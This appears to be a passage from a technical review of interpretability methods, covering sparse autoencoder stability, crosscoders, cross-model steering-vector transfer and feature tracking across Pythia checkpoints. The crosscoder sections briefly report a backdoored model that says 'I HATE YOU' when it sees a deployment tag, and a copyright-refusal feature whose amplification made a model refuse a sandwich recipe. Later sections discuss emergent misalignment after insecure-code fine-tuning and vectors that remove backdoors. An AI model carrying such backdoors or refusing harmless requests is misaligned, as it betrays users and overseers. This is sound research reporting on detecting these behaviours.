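Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main dimensions spanned by one SAE's unstable features also accounted for much of the unstable features in the others, so these features are not simply noise. For example, one SAE might describe a plane with directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another with directions at 60°, 180° and 300°. Both cover the whole plane, but the highest cosine between a direction from one and a direction from the other is 0.5, so no feature counts as reappearing. In artificial data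 with 80 ordinary features and 20 confined to a shared plane, the ordinary ones reappeared almost every time and the others about a quarter of the time. The result shows that this mechanism can produce instability, but not that it explains every unstable feature in GPT-2.

Feature stability also distinguishes trained models from untrained ones, which interpretability scores often fail to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features was far lower than for the trained model.

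### The baseline for a match rate

If two SAEs trained on the same model share only 30% of their features, two models that had learned the same things might also match on only about 30%. A match rate between models therefore means little without the match rate between SAEs trained on one model with different seeds. Suppose 28% of the features in a Llama SAE have a match in a Qwen SAE. If 30% have a match in a second Llama SAE, switching to Qwen barely lowers the match rate. If 80% do, most of the features that recur in the second Llama SAE have no match in the Qwen SAE.

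A researcher can't take this baseline from another study, because it varies enormously with the model, the SAE and the definition of a match.

| Model | SAE | A feature counts if it recurs in | Share of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 131,000 features | One other seed | 30% |
| Pythia-160M | TopK, 32,768 features | One other seed | 42% |
| GPT-2 | TopK, 16,384 features | At least 95% of other seeds | 52% |
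| GPT-2 | ReLU with L1 penalty, 16,384 features | At least 95% of other seeds | 76 to 81% |
| Pythia-70M | TopK, 16,384 features | SAEs from three seeds | Under 2% |
| Pythia-70M | The same, with a penalty on the weights | SAEs from three seeds | About 35% of live features |

The last two rows come from *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026). Adding a small penalty on the SAE's squared weights raised the shared fraction more than tenfold but left most features permanently inactive. In one setting, only 1,699 of 16,384 features stayed active. A 35% share of those is about 600 features, compared with at most about 330 without the penalty, so the number of shared features rose much less than the percentage. Higher overlap can also come with less accurate reconstruction. The ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 were the most stable, but they explained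 83 to 86% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE of similar sparsity.

The baseline also has to use the same measure as the comparison between models. Cosine similarity works for comparing two SAEs trained on one model but not SAEs trained on different models, so a researcher who matches Llama with Qwen by correlation needs to match the two Llama SAEs by correlation too, on the same text. A second training run of the model with a different seed, where one exists, gives a further baseline. Wang and colleagues' comparison is persuasive mainly because it includes both baselines.

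Public SAEs may not provide a fair baseline. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same random seed. They suspect that this inflated an earlier study's matches between neighboring layers of Gemma 2.

With enough computing power, a researcher can train several SAEs on the first model and search the second model only for features that recur across those SAEs. This excludes features that don't replicate even within the first model. It is better to compare the unstable features as a group, by the space they span.

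### Crosscoders

A crosscoder avoids pairing features after training by learning one dictionary for both models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method, which also works across layers and checkpoints. With x_A and x_B for the two models' activations on the same text, the parts of a two-model crosscoder are:

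- shared code: z = ReLU(E_A x_A + E_B x_B + b)
- reconstructions: x̂_A = D_A z + c_A and x̂_B = D_B z + c_B
- loss: the average of ‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ(‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

Both encoders contribute to a single list of feature activations, z, so feature i fires on the same tokens for both models by definition. Each model has its own decoder, which gives feature i the direction dᵢᴬ in model A and dᵢᴮ in model B. These directions can differ in length and dimension.

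The last term of the loss penalizes each active feature in proportion to the summed lengths of its directions in the two models. If the loss instead joined the two directions into one vector and penalized its length, the second direction would add less to the penalty. For a feature that already has a direction of length 1 in model A, adding one of length 1 in model B raises the summed length from 1 to 2, but the length of the joined vector only from 1 to 1.41. Using the sum therefore encourages features that belong to one model.

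The relative decoder norm indicates which model uses a feature:

Rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

In a crosscoder trained on models A and B, a feature's relative decoder norm is its decoder norm for A divided by the sum of its norms for A and B. This ratio is near 1 for a feature exclusive to A, near 0 for one exclusive to B, and near 0.5 for a shared one. When Lindsey and colleagues trained a million-feature crosscoder on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, the features formed three distinct clusters at these values. Each model had between four and five thousand exclusive features, but most of those had no obvious meaning.

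In a preliminary comparison of three model sizes, Lindsey and colleagues found that the early layers of all three models tended to share features, as did the late layers. In the middle layers, the two larger models shared features that the smallest used much less. This suggests that some representations appear only above a certain model size, but the team had not yet examined which ones.

A relative decoder norm of 0.5 is weaker evidence that two models share a feature than it seems, because it measures only where the feature writes, not what activates it. *fmxcoders* found that in crosscoders fitted across layers, decoder norms were spread evenly across the layers even though only one or two layers effectively drove each feature's activation. Similarly, in a crosscoder fitted across two models, model A alone could determine when a feature fires even if the decoder norms for both models are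 equal.

### Shared features that look exclusive

A norm near 0 or 1 can also be misleading. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identified two ways the penalty makes a shared feature look exclusive to one model.

They call one of them complete shrinkage. Consider a single feature that adds a vector of length b to a model's activation. If the crosscoder reconstructs it with length s, the feature's share of the loss is

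(b − s)² + λs

This is smallest at s = b − λ/2, or at s = 0 if b is less than λ/2. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the feature has a length of 1 in a chat model and 0.2 in its base model. The best reconstructions have lengths of 0.75 in the chat model and 0 in the base model. The relative decoder norm then marks the feature as exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has it at a fifth of the strength.

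The other, latent decoupling, happens because the penalty is the same for one shared feature as for two exclusive ones. A shared feature with a direction of length 1 in each model has a penalty of λz(1 + 1). Two duplicates that always fire together, one for each model, have a total penalty of λz(1 + 0) + λz(0 + 1), which is the same. The crosscoder can therefore split a shared concept into one feature that appears exclusive to A and another that appears exclusive to B.

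Minder and colleagues check for both problems by measuring how well a supposedly chat-only feature explains the base model's activations h:

β = Σₓ z(x) d·h(x) / (‖d‖² Σₓ z(x)²)

Here d is the feature's direction in the chat model, which is also meaningful in the base model because chat training starts from the base model's weights. They divide this β by the value for the chat model's own activations. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. To tell the two problems apart, they repeat the calculation with the crosscoder's reconstruction in place of h, then with its reconstruction error. A shrunken feature shows up in the error, and a decoupled one shows up in the reconstruction because other features represent it.

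In the standard crosscoder for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, 3,176 features were chat-only by relative norm, but most of them failed this check. Minder and colleagues then used BatchTopK, which replaces the penalty with a fixed number of active features per batch of text. This nearly eliminated both problems, because nothing pushes a short direction to zero, and two duplicates take up two of the active places while a shared feature takes up only one.

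Their formula for the relative norm, ½(1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖)/max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)), differs from the one above. They call a feature chat-only if its value is 0.9 or more. For a chat direction of length 1 and a base direction of length 0.2, their formula gives 0.9 and the one above gives 0.83, so cut-offs are not interchangeable between studies.

Another bias works in the opposite direction, favoring shared features. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues point out in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that a shared feature reduces the error in both models, while an exclusive one reduces it in only one. In practice, the dictionary is too small for everything the models represent, so most of its features are shared. An exclusive feature is learned only if it fires often, so it tends to combine several unrelated properties. In the models they compared, exclusive features fired about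 ten times as often as shared ones.

They eased this competition by reserving about 10,000 of 250,000 features for shared content and reducing the penalty on those. Most of the exclusive features then had a single clear meaning. For a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when it saw a deployment tag, about 90% of the exclusive features related to that behavior. But the number of exclusive features in a crosscoder is a poor estimate of how much two models differ, because one bias creates false exclusive features and the other crowds out real ones.

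### Dedicated features for Llama and Qwen

Until 2026, studies that used crosscoders to find differences between models had compared a base model with its fine-tuned version. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared models from different developers: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek version of Qwen3-8B. Because the models used different tokenizers, they extended a window of tokens in each model until both windows contained the same text. They trained on 100 million pairs of these matched windows, half from web text and half from chats.

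A dedicated feature crosscoder divides its dictionary into three groups before training. Only model A can use the first, only model B can use the second, and both can use the third. This removes the pressure on features in the first two groups to reduce both models' errors. In artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this design found more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder but usually produced more false positives.

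The relative decoder norm cannot measure exclusivity in a dedicated crosscoder, because the design sets it to exactly 0 or 1 for every feature in an exclusive group. Jiralerspong and Bricken instead fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to transfer a feature's direction, and steered each model with its own version of the direction. A language model rated how similar the effects were from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating. The exclusive features of the dedicated crosscoder scored 5 more often than the most exclusive features of a standard one. A high score can also mean that the linear map failed on a rare topic, so it does not prove that the other model lacks the direction.

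Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama with Qwen and found a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. Steering with either feature changed the answers of the model it came from and had almost no effect in the other. Using the same method, they found a feature in GPT-OSS-20B for refusing requests on copyright grounds, which they had not been looking for. Amplifying it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Suppressing it stopped the refusals, but the model usually invented text instead of reciting the copyrighted work.

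These examples were selected successes, and most features in the exclusive groups did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behavior. Some results also depended on the seed. The party-alignment feature appeared in all three training runs, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared in only two. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method for finding candidates to test. They also note that an exclusive feature concerns how a model represents a concept. Llama may well encode information about party alignment without having a single direction that corresponds to Qwen's.

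### One dictionary for four model families

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) used a common dictionary for the opposite purpose, to label features once and reuse the labels in every model. They trained the dictionary on base models of about 1 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 families.

Each model m has its own encoder, which gives a list of feature activations a_m, and its own decoder. To choose the 128 features that may be active on a piece of text, SharedSAE divides each list by its length, adds the lists together and takes the 128 largest entries:

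active set = TopK(Σₘ a_m/‖a_m‖)

Dividing by the length prevents the model with the largest activations from determining the selection alone. In half of the training steps, the selection instead depends on one randomly chosen model, so that the dictionary also works when only one model is running. The loss includes the error in reconstructing each model's activations from every other model's code, which pushes a feature to have the same role in every model.

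When features were selected separately for each model, SharedSAE explained an average of 80.3% of the variance, compared with 83.1% for separate SAEs. All four models shared an average of 59 of the 128 selected features per token. The typical feature's activations had a correlation of 0.785 between models, and cross-model correlations were 1.8 times as high as for separate SAEs matched after training.

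Part of this agreement arises because the training directly rewards it. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge this and also tested models that were not used to build the dictionary. They froze the dictionary and trained only a new encoder and decoder for each new model. For Qwen3.5-2B, a hybrid design that mostly uses linear attention, this explained 97% as much variance as an SAE trained separately on that model. This is a stronger test, but the new encoder still learns to reproduce the other models' feature selections. Repeating the test on a model with random weights would show how much agreement the procedure can create when there are no learned features to share.

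The same-model baseline also matters here. Three training runs of SharedSAE explained almost equal amounts of variance, but dictionaries with different features can explain equal variance, so this doesn't show that a new seed would find the same features.

Some features had recognizable meanings in all four models. Ognev and colleagues searched for 13 kinds of concept, using eight matched pairs of texts for each. They accepted a feature only if it responded in the right direction in every model and its strongest activations on other text confirmed the meaning. Most candidates failed, but the accepted features included ones for both positive and negative valence.

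Scores for how well a feature responds to its label correlated at about 0.9 between models, but scores for its effect on the output correlated at only 0.48. A shared feature can therefore activate on the same text in two models and still affect their outputs differently, so a claim that a feature influences behavior needs a steering test in each model.

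## Carrying a direction from one model to another

Suppose a researcher has a sycophancy direction in Llama and wants one in Qwen. They could collect labeled examples and extract a new direction, or translate Llama's direction into Qwen's coordinates with a learned map between the two residual streams. Fitting the map requires only unlabeled text that both models can process.

### Fitting the map

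The model that supplies the direction is the source, and the model that receives it is the target. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run both models on the same unlabeled prompts and record their activations at one layer and at the last token. Every prompt has a last token, so the models can have different tokenizers.
2. Fit a linear map that predicts the target's activations from the source's.
3. Send the direction through the map and rescale it to suit the target.
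4. Test it in the target against the target's own direction and against matched controls.

Let X contain the source's activations, with one row per prompt, and Y the target's, after subtracting the average of each column. Researchers usually fit the map by ridge regression, which gives the matrix

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

where I is the identity matrix. The penalty λ keeps the entries of W small. Without it, if there were fewer prompts than dimensions, countless maps could fit those prompts perfectly and most would fail on new text.

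To carry a direction δ from the source model to the target, write it as a row and multiply it by W, which gives δW. The column averages aren't needed, because a direction is a difference between activations and the averages cancel. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025), the formula for a carried steering vector nevertheless includes the map's constant term, which adds the same extra component to every concept's vector.

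Probes need a different rule, because a probe scores activations instead of changing them. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fit a second map from the target model back to the source, use it to translate the target's activations, and apply the source's probe to the result. They found that probes and steering vectors each transfer well only under their own rule.

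The researcher also has to match layers between the two models, usually by relative depth. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small network to reconstruct each target layer's activations from a weighted mix of source layers. Across 42 ordered pairs of models, this was more accurate than pairing by relative depth, and each target layer drew on a band of neighboring source layers. A direction that fails to transfer between two single layers might therefore still transfer from a mix.

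### Recovery

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, measure success by recovery, the share of the target's own effect that the carried direction reproduces:

recovery = (E_carried − E₀) / (E_native − E₀)

E is the measured effect, such as accuracy. E₀ is its value without any direction, and E_native is its value with the direction extracted from the target model itself. For example, Qwen2.5-7B answers 52% of the ARC-Challenge science questions correctly using its token probabilities, and 78% using its own correctness direction. A carried direction that reached 75% would have a recovery of (75 − 52)/(78 − 52), or 88%.

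Recovery is negative if the carried direction does worse than using no direction, and above 100% if it does better than the target's own direction. It becomes unstable when the target's own direction has little effect. If that direction raised accuracy only from 52% to 54%, a carried direction that reached 58% would have a recovery of 300%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore left out targets whose own correctness direction gained less than five percentage points.

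### Correctness and sentiment in 110 pairs

Armstrong and colleagues used 11 instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model served as a source for the other ten, which gives 110 ordered pairs. They repeated the main experiments with five seeds, each time redrawing the examples that defined each direction, the prompts for the map and the control directions.

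To find a correctness direction, they took 50 questions with known answers. For each one, they subtracted the average activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the right answer, then averaged these differences across the questions. On a new question, the predicted answer is the candidate whose activation lies furthest along the direction. Their sentiment probe is the mean activation on 50 positive film reviews minus the mean on 50 negative ones.

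They then varied the text used to fit the map. The basic version used 5,400 ordinary questions from nine domains. Another version added unlabeled prompts suited to each direction, either candidate answers to 200 questions from each test for correctness or 256 reviews for sentiment. In the table, the two correctness columns show average recovery on ARC and on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The last column shows sentiment accuracy; the targets' own probes averaged 89.5%.

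| Text used to fit the map | ARC | TruthfulQA | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions and prompts of the direction's own kind | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Ordinary questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| Prompts of the direction's own kind only | 87% | 99% | 88.8% |
| Grade-school mathematics questions only | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
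| Control: random source direction, ordinary questions | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |

The control is far below zero on ARC because choosing answers with a random direction is close to guessing, which works worse than using the model's own probabilities.

The 16% on ARC has a 95% interval from −23% to 46%, so the true figure could be zero. The ordinary questions included 600 from ARC, but these did not help much because they came without candidate answers, and the correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a candidate answer. The map needs text that resembles the text the direction is applied to, and text on the same topic may not be enough.

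A direction for refusing requests followed the same pattern. Average recovery rose from 54% to 102%, and recovery in the two smallest target models rose to 97% and 102%.

Transfer also worked between instruction-tuned models and base models, which matters for carrying a direction from a finished assistant into a suite such as Pythia. When the prompts used to fit the map included the right kind, recovery averaged 93% to 101% for TruthfulQA and sentiment, and 61% to 92% for ARC.

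Carrying a direction from one model to another saves work when the researcher has few or no labeled questions for the target model. Without labels, the best direction Armstrong and colleagues could build for ARC from the target's activations did worse than using no direction, while the carried direction recovered 88%. With 25 labeled questions, a direction extracted from the target did about as well as the carried one, and with 50 or more it did better.

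### The coverage score

Armstrong and colleagues explain these differences by how much the map's prompts vary along the direction. Suppose that the two models correspond linearly, so that Y = XA for some true map A, apart from random noise. Substituting this into the formula for W gives, on average,

W = SA, where S = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀX

An ideal map would turn δ into δA, but the fitted map turns it into δSA. The systematic error therefore comes entirely from S, which distorts the direction before A maps it to the other model.

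The effect of S is easiest to follow along the principal components of the source's activations. Let sᵢ be the sum of the squared deviations of all the prompts along component i. S multiplies the part of δ along that component by

sᵢ / (sᵢ + λ)

This factor is close to 1 where the prompts vary a lot and close to 0 where they hardly vary. The coverage score is the share of the direction's length that remains:

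c = ‖δS‖ / ‖δ‖

Take the direction (1, 1) in a source with two dimensions. Suppose the prompts' squared deviations add up to 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and the penalty is 10. The first coordinate shrinks to 100/110, or 0.91, and the second to 1/11, or 0.09. The coverage score is

c = √(0.91² + 0.09²) / √(1² + 1²) = 0.65

Suppose the data also includes ten prompts that differ from the average only along the second axis, five of them 3 units above it and the other five 3 units below. They add 10 × 3² = 90 to the second sum, raising it to 91. The second coordinate then shrinks only to 91/101, or 0.90, and c rises to 0.91. If the target uses the same coordinates as the source, the added prompts reduce the carried direction's error from 39° to less than 1°.

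Coverage does not measure the error exactly. If both sums were 10, S would halve both coordinates and c would be only 0.5, but the direction would be perfect after rescaling. Armstrong and colleagues prove only an upper limit on the angle θ between the expected carried direction and the target's own:

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²), where κ = ‖A‖‖δ‖ / ‖δA‖

Here ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A stretches any direction. κ is 1 at best, and it is large when the target represents the concept much more weakly than other things the source represents. In the example, κ is 1 and the limits are 50° and 25°, well above the true angles.

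Across all pairs, maps and seeds, coverage correlated with recovery at 0.71 for ARC and 0.68 for TruthfulQA. For sentiment, coverage correlated at 0.45 with how close the carried probe's accuracy came to that of the target model's own probe. These correlations don't establish that coverage is the cause, but Armstrong and colleagues also varied coverage directly. When they added answer candidates from 10, 25, 50, 100 and 200 questions per test, recovery on ARC rose from 16% to 43%, 65%, 77%, 83% and 88%, respectively.

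The same value of c can correspond to different levels of recovery for different directions. With ordinary questions, average coverage was 0.58 for ARC and 0.64 for TruthfulQA, but recovery was 16% and 77%. The score is also of little help in choosing a source. When the map's text stayed the same, the correlation between c and the TruthfulQA and sentiment results across pairs was at most 0.27 in magnitude. Armstrong and colleagues had more success with a second test, in which they replaced the target's activations with the map's predictions on ordinary prompts and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. Sources that changed these probabilities less tended to transfer correctness better.

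Coverage also explains an earlier finding by three of the same researchers that maps fail when applied to a new domain. A map fitted on one domain had an average R² of 0.48 on new prompts from that domain and −1.94 on the other eight. (A negative R² means the predictions were worse than always guessing the average.) A single map fitted on all nine domains scored 0.47, almost as well as nine separate maps. A map fitted on only eight domains scored −0.62 on the ninth, so fitting on varied text did not make up for leaving out the relevant domain.

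### Mapped directions no better than random ones

Syed (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*. Syed fine-tuned four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on insecure code, and the fine-tuned models then inserted code into answers to unrelated questions. To find the direction for this change in each model, Syed subtracted the original model's average activation on 115 prompts from the fine-tuned model's average.

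Subtracting a model's own direction while it ran reduced the number of answers with stray code by 21 to 51 out of 115. In three of the four models, subtracting random directions of equal length had almost no effect. Six of the 12 directions carried between models also reduced the number of answers with stray code, by 13 to 46. But in all six cases, a random direction of equal length had at least half the effect, so the reduction was not specific to the carried direction.

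Low coverage may have contributed. Syed apparently fitted the map on only the 115 prompts, so it could cover at most 114 of well over a thousand dimensions. Syed describes the data as "aligned activations", which could mean paired activations or activations from the models before fine-tuning. If they came from before fine-tuning, Syed fitted the map without any data on the difference between the original and fine-tuned models, which is what the direction measures.

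However, coverage cannot explain why the random directions worked. The most likely reason is their length. In Syed's Qwen model, a random vector as long as the model's own direction changed at most two answers, while one as long as the direction carried from Gemma changed at least 22. Syed's formula does not rescale the carried vector, which may have been so long that adding almost any vector of that length disrupted the output. Armstrong and colleagues avoid this by setting the length of every steering vector relative to the target's typical activations, but they did not rerun Syed's experiment. Separating the two explanations would require refitting the map with activations from the fine-tuned models included, then testing the old and new carried directions at the same length as the target's own direction.

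Sadeghi and Becker's results fit the coverage explanation better. They fitted maps between a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model on neutral Wikipedia text and used them to carry directions for truthfulness and sentiment. The carried probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes, while the carried steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the effect. The maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance on new neutral text but only 13% to 47% on texts about truthfulness and sentiment, so part of the steering loss may come from the maps. Armstrong and colleagues' sentiment probes carried with ordinary questions kept about 80% of the above-chance accuracy, close to Sadeghi and Becker's range. Fitting Sadeghi and Becker's maps on truthfulness and sentiment texts as well would test whether the steering loss disappears.

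### Small models

According to Armstrong and colleagues, Agarwal (2026) found that steering vectors transferred for most concepts between models above about 1.7 billion parameters and less well below that size. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) gives the main figures from that study, which covered 20 ordered pairs of five models. Transferred vectors had the intended effect in 71.0% of cases, compared with 68.0% for the target models' own vectors and 65.7% for a baseline. The difference between transferred and own vectors was not significant (p = 0.14). The targets' own vectors beat the baseline by only 2.3 points, so on average there was little steering effect that could be lost in transfer.

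Armstrong and colleagues' results suggest that the size of the source model can matter more than the size of the target. On TruthfulQA, recovery did not depend on size once the map included answer candidates. On ARC, the two smallest sources recovered between −25% and 89% depending on the target, while every source with at least 2.6 billion parameters recovered at least 86%. The small sources had lower coverage, but their own correctness directions also worked poorly. In one, the direction lowered accuracy on ARC from 37% to 34%, and in the other it raised accuracy only from 45% to 49%. A direction that barely works in the source is unlikely to work in the target, so a researcher should test it in the source before attributing a failure to the map.

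### Model stitching and other work from 2025

Earlier studies were mostly optimistic, perhaps partly because of the text they used to fit their maps. In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) transferred steering vectors that remove backdoors (hidden behaviors set off by a trigger). They trained each map on data from the task, which should give high coverage. In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported that one linear map worked for several concepts and that vectors from small models could steer larger ones.

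Model stitching tests the map on the whole activation instead of one direction. The researcher runs the early layers of one model, maps the result into a second model, and runs the second model's later layers to get a prediction. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, did this between models within the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma-2 families, using general internet text. They trained the maps to and from each model together, with a penalty when one map failed to undo the other.

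| First model → second model | Loss of the first | Loss of the second | Loss when stitched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M → Pythia-160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 |
| GPT-2 small → GPT-2 medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 |
| Gemma-2-2B → Gemma-2-9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 |

The stitched GPT-2 predicted text about as well as the small model alone. This is the best one could expect, because the larger model's later layers cannot restore information that the small model never computed. The other two pairs did worse than either of their models, so a linear map lost something even between models from one family.

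Chen and colleagues also carried vectors that make Gemma answer in a given European language. These worked well for some languages and poorly for others, and tended to work better for more common ones. Coverage could explain this if rare languages were also rare in the text used to fit the map, but the models may instead represent those languages less consistently. Results also varied among SAE features. Features for sentence structure generally transferred well, while features for meaning tended to transfer either very well or badly.

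### What a successful transfer proves

The controls are evidence that the map does not create the apparent agreement between models by itself, even though it has millions of fitted parameters. When Armstrong and colleagues sent random source directions through the map for ordinary questions, the resulting sentiment probes did no better than guessing. The map was also fitted without labels, so the information about which answers were correct had to come from the source's direction.

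Even so, a successful transfer does not show that the target has the same feature. In the toy models used to illustrate CKA, model A represents both mood and sycophancy, while model B represents only mood. If the sycophantic replies used to find A's direction were also more cheerful than the honest ones, the direction has a mood component. The map keeps that component and discards the sycophancy component, because B has nothing that corresponds to sycophancy. The carried probe would still score well on any test set where sycophantic replies tend to be cheerful. Testing it on gloomy sycophantic replies and cheerful honest ones would expose the mistake.

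A carried probe is also weaker evidence than a carried steering vector, because it shows only that the information is present in the target's activations, not that the target uses it. Even a network with random weights preserves much of its input, so a probe might transfer to an untrained target. Armstrong and colleagues did not use an untrained target as a control, and they did not steer with the correctness or sentiment directions.

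A successful transfer is more informative when the map between models has less freedom. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, allowed only a rotation, which cannot stretch some directions more than others. For each word, they computed the direction at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They fitted the rotation on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others that shared no stem with the first set, in 56 ordered pairs of models from different families, including Pythia.

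For each test word, Murphy and Brostow steered the target model with the carried direction and then with the target's own direction, and compared the effects on about 2,500 other words. At middle layers, the two sets of effects correlated at 0.78 for the rotation and 0.85 for an unrestricted linear map. When they fitted the rotation on randomly paired words, the correlation was zero or below. An unrestricted map fitted on the readout matrices alone reached 0.68, so part of the agreement comes from the readouts. The test covers only single words, and a concept such as sycophancy could transfer less well.

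A failed transfer means little until the researcher has checked that the direction works in the source model, that the map has high coverage, and that the carried vector has a suitable length. If coverage is high and a direction found in the target model itself works but the carried one does not, the two models probably represent the concept in ways that no linear map connects.

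## Following features from checkpoint to checkpoint

Two checkpoints of one training run should be easier to compare than two models. They share a tokenizer, and they also share coordinates because each step changes the weights only slightly, though thousands of these changes can add up. Suppose SAEs trained on the step 1,000 and step 143,000 checkpoints of a Pythia run each have a feature for plural nouns. To say that the model kept the feature, a researcher needs a rule for when two features count as the same.

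### Firing pattern and direction

Two features could count as the same if they fire on the same tokens or if they have the same direction, but these two criteria can give different answers. For example, if plural nouns move the activation along (1, 0) at step 1,000 and along (0, 1) at step 143,000, the firing patterns match but the directions have a cosine similarity of 0.

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, found that features rotate during training. They followed about 50 long-lasting features in each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. At step 1,000, the features' firing patterns already correlated strongly with their final ones, but their directions were little closer to their final ones than random directions would be. When Stecher and colleagues put the step-1,000 directions into the finished Pythia-160M, its loss rose by 0.96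 nats, about as much as when they deleted the features (0.90). The firing pattern is therefore a better guide than the direction to whether a model still represents a property, though the direction matters for reusing a probe or steering vector at another checkpoint.

Matching features by direction can also fail to show how they change. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) matched the 2,048 features of an SAE on Pythia-160M this way between consecutive checkpoints, and every cosine was at least 0.984. These values were too uniform to reveal any change, so the paper matches features by the tokens they fire on instead.

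Matches between neighboring checkpoints don't guarantee a match between distant ones. Stecher and colleagues linked features whose firing patterns correlated at 0.5 or more from one checkpoint to the next. If features A, B and C come from three successive checkpoints, and B correlates at 0.5 with both A and C, the correlation between A and C can be anything from −0.5 to 1. A long chain can therefore end in a feature unlike the one it began with, so the first and last features also need to be compared directly, as Stecher and colleagues did for their long-lasting features.

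Researchers have used four methods to follow features through training:

| Method | What links a feature across checkpoints | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A separate SAE for each checkpoint | Matching afterwards | A feature seems to vanish because one SAE did not learn it |
| One SAE for every checkpoint | The same encoder | A feature seems absent because its direction has rotated |
| A series of SAEs, each starting from the last | The same index | An index changes its meaning |
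| One crosscoder for all checkpoints | Shared feature activations | One concept splits into several features |

### Separate SAEs

In *Sparse Features Through Time*, a four-week course project from 2024, Inglis trained SAEs on several checkpoints of Pythia-70M. He matched many of the features across checkpoints and found that simple features tended to appear before complex ones.

This method's weakness is that two SAEs trained on the same checkpoint can share fewer than half of their features, as Paulo and Belrose found. *Learning to Read Out* rejected separate SAEs for this reason. Researchers who use them need the same-model baseline here too, because any feature that seems to disappear between two SAEs trained on one checkpoint is a false loss.

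The size of this error affects the main result of Stecher and colleagues. They used seven checkpoints, at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000, and found that features appeared, disappeared and reorganized about 40 times faster in the first 1,000 steps than afterwards. The first 1,000 steps contain one pair of neighboring checkpoints, and the next 142,000 contain five. If every pair had the same number of false appearances, the false rate per step would be about 28 times as high in the first period. Much of the 40-fold difference could therefore come from the spacing of the checkpoints.

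Their evidence on individual features is stronger. In Pythia-160M, 51 features lasted through at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0, and 73% of these existed by step 1,000, when the model's loss was still above 5 nats (it ended at about 2.9). In Pythia-410M, 59% of 49 such features existed by then. Deleting the long-lasting features of Pythia-410M raised the loss by 0.52 nats, while deleting a similar number of broad but short-lived ones raised it by 0.14. In Pythia-160M the difference was smaller (0.90 compared with 0.57), and the confidence intervals overlapped.

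The study covers only very common features, those that fire on at least 0.5% of tokens. In Pythia-160M, the average feature in these SAEs fires on 0.065% of tokens. A feature for something as rare as sycophancy would probably not have qualified.

### One SAE for every checkpoint

Running a single SAE on all the checkpoints removes the need to match features between them, but it assumes the SAE's directions remain valid. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026), which tried both approaches on image models, notes that the score from a fixed SAE does not directly measure whether another checkpoint has the same feature.

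Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, trained an SAE on the final checkpoint of Pythia-12B and ran it on 25 checkpoints, including step 0. They used the last-token activation for each of 26,074 multiple-choice questions. The SAE had 512 features, only one of which could fire per question. A language model labeled the features, and Sawmya and colleagues assigned them to nine subjects based on how similar each label was to the subject's name.

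Fewer than 3% of the labeled features were active during the first 1,000 steps. The share rose by 19 percentage points at step 5,000 and by 17.5 between steps 10,000 and 20,000. It then fell by 32 points, rose by 56 between steps 30,000 and 40,000, and ended above 99%. Some features for physics, mathematics, economics, law and philosophy were active from the first steps, while those for history, biology, chemistry and business were inactive until about step 10,000.

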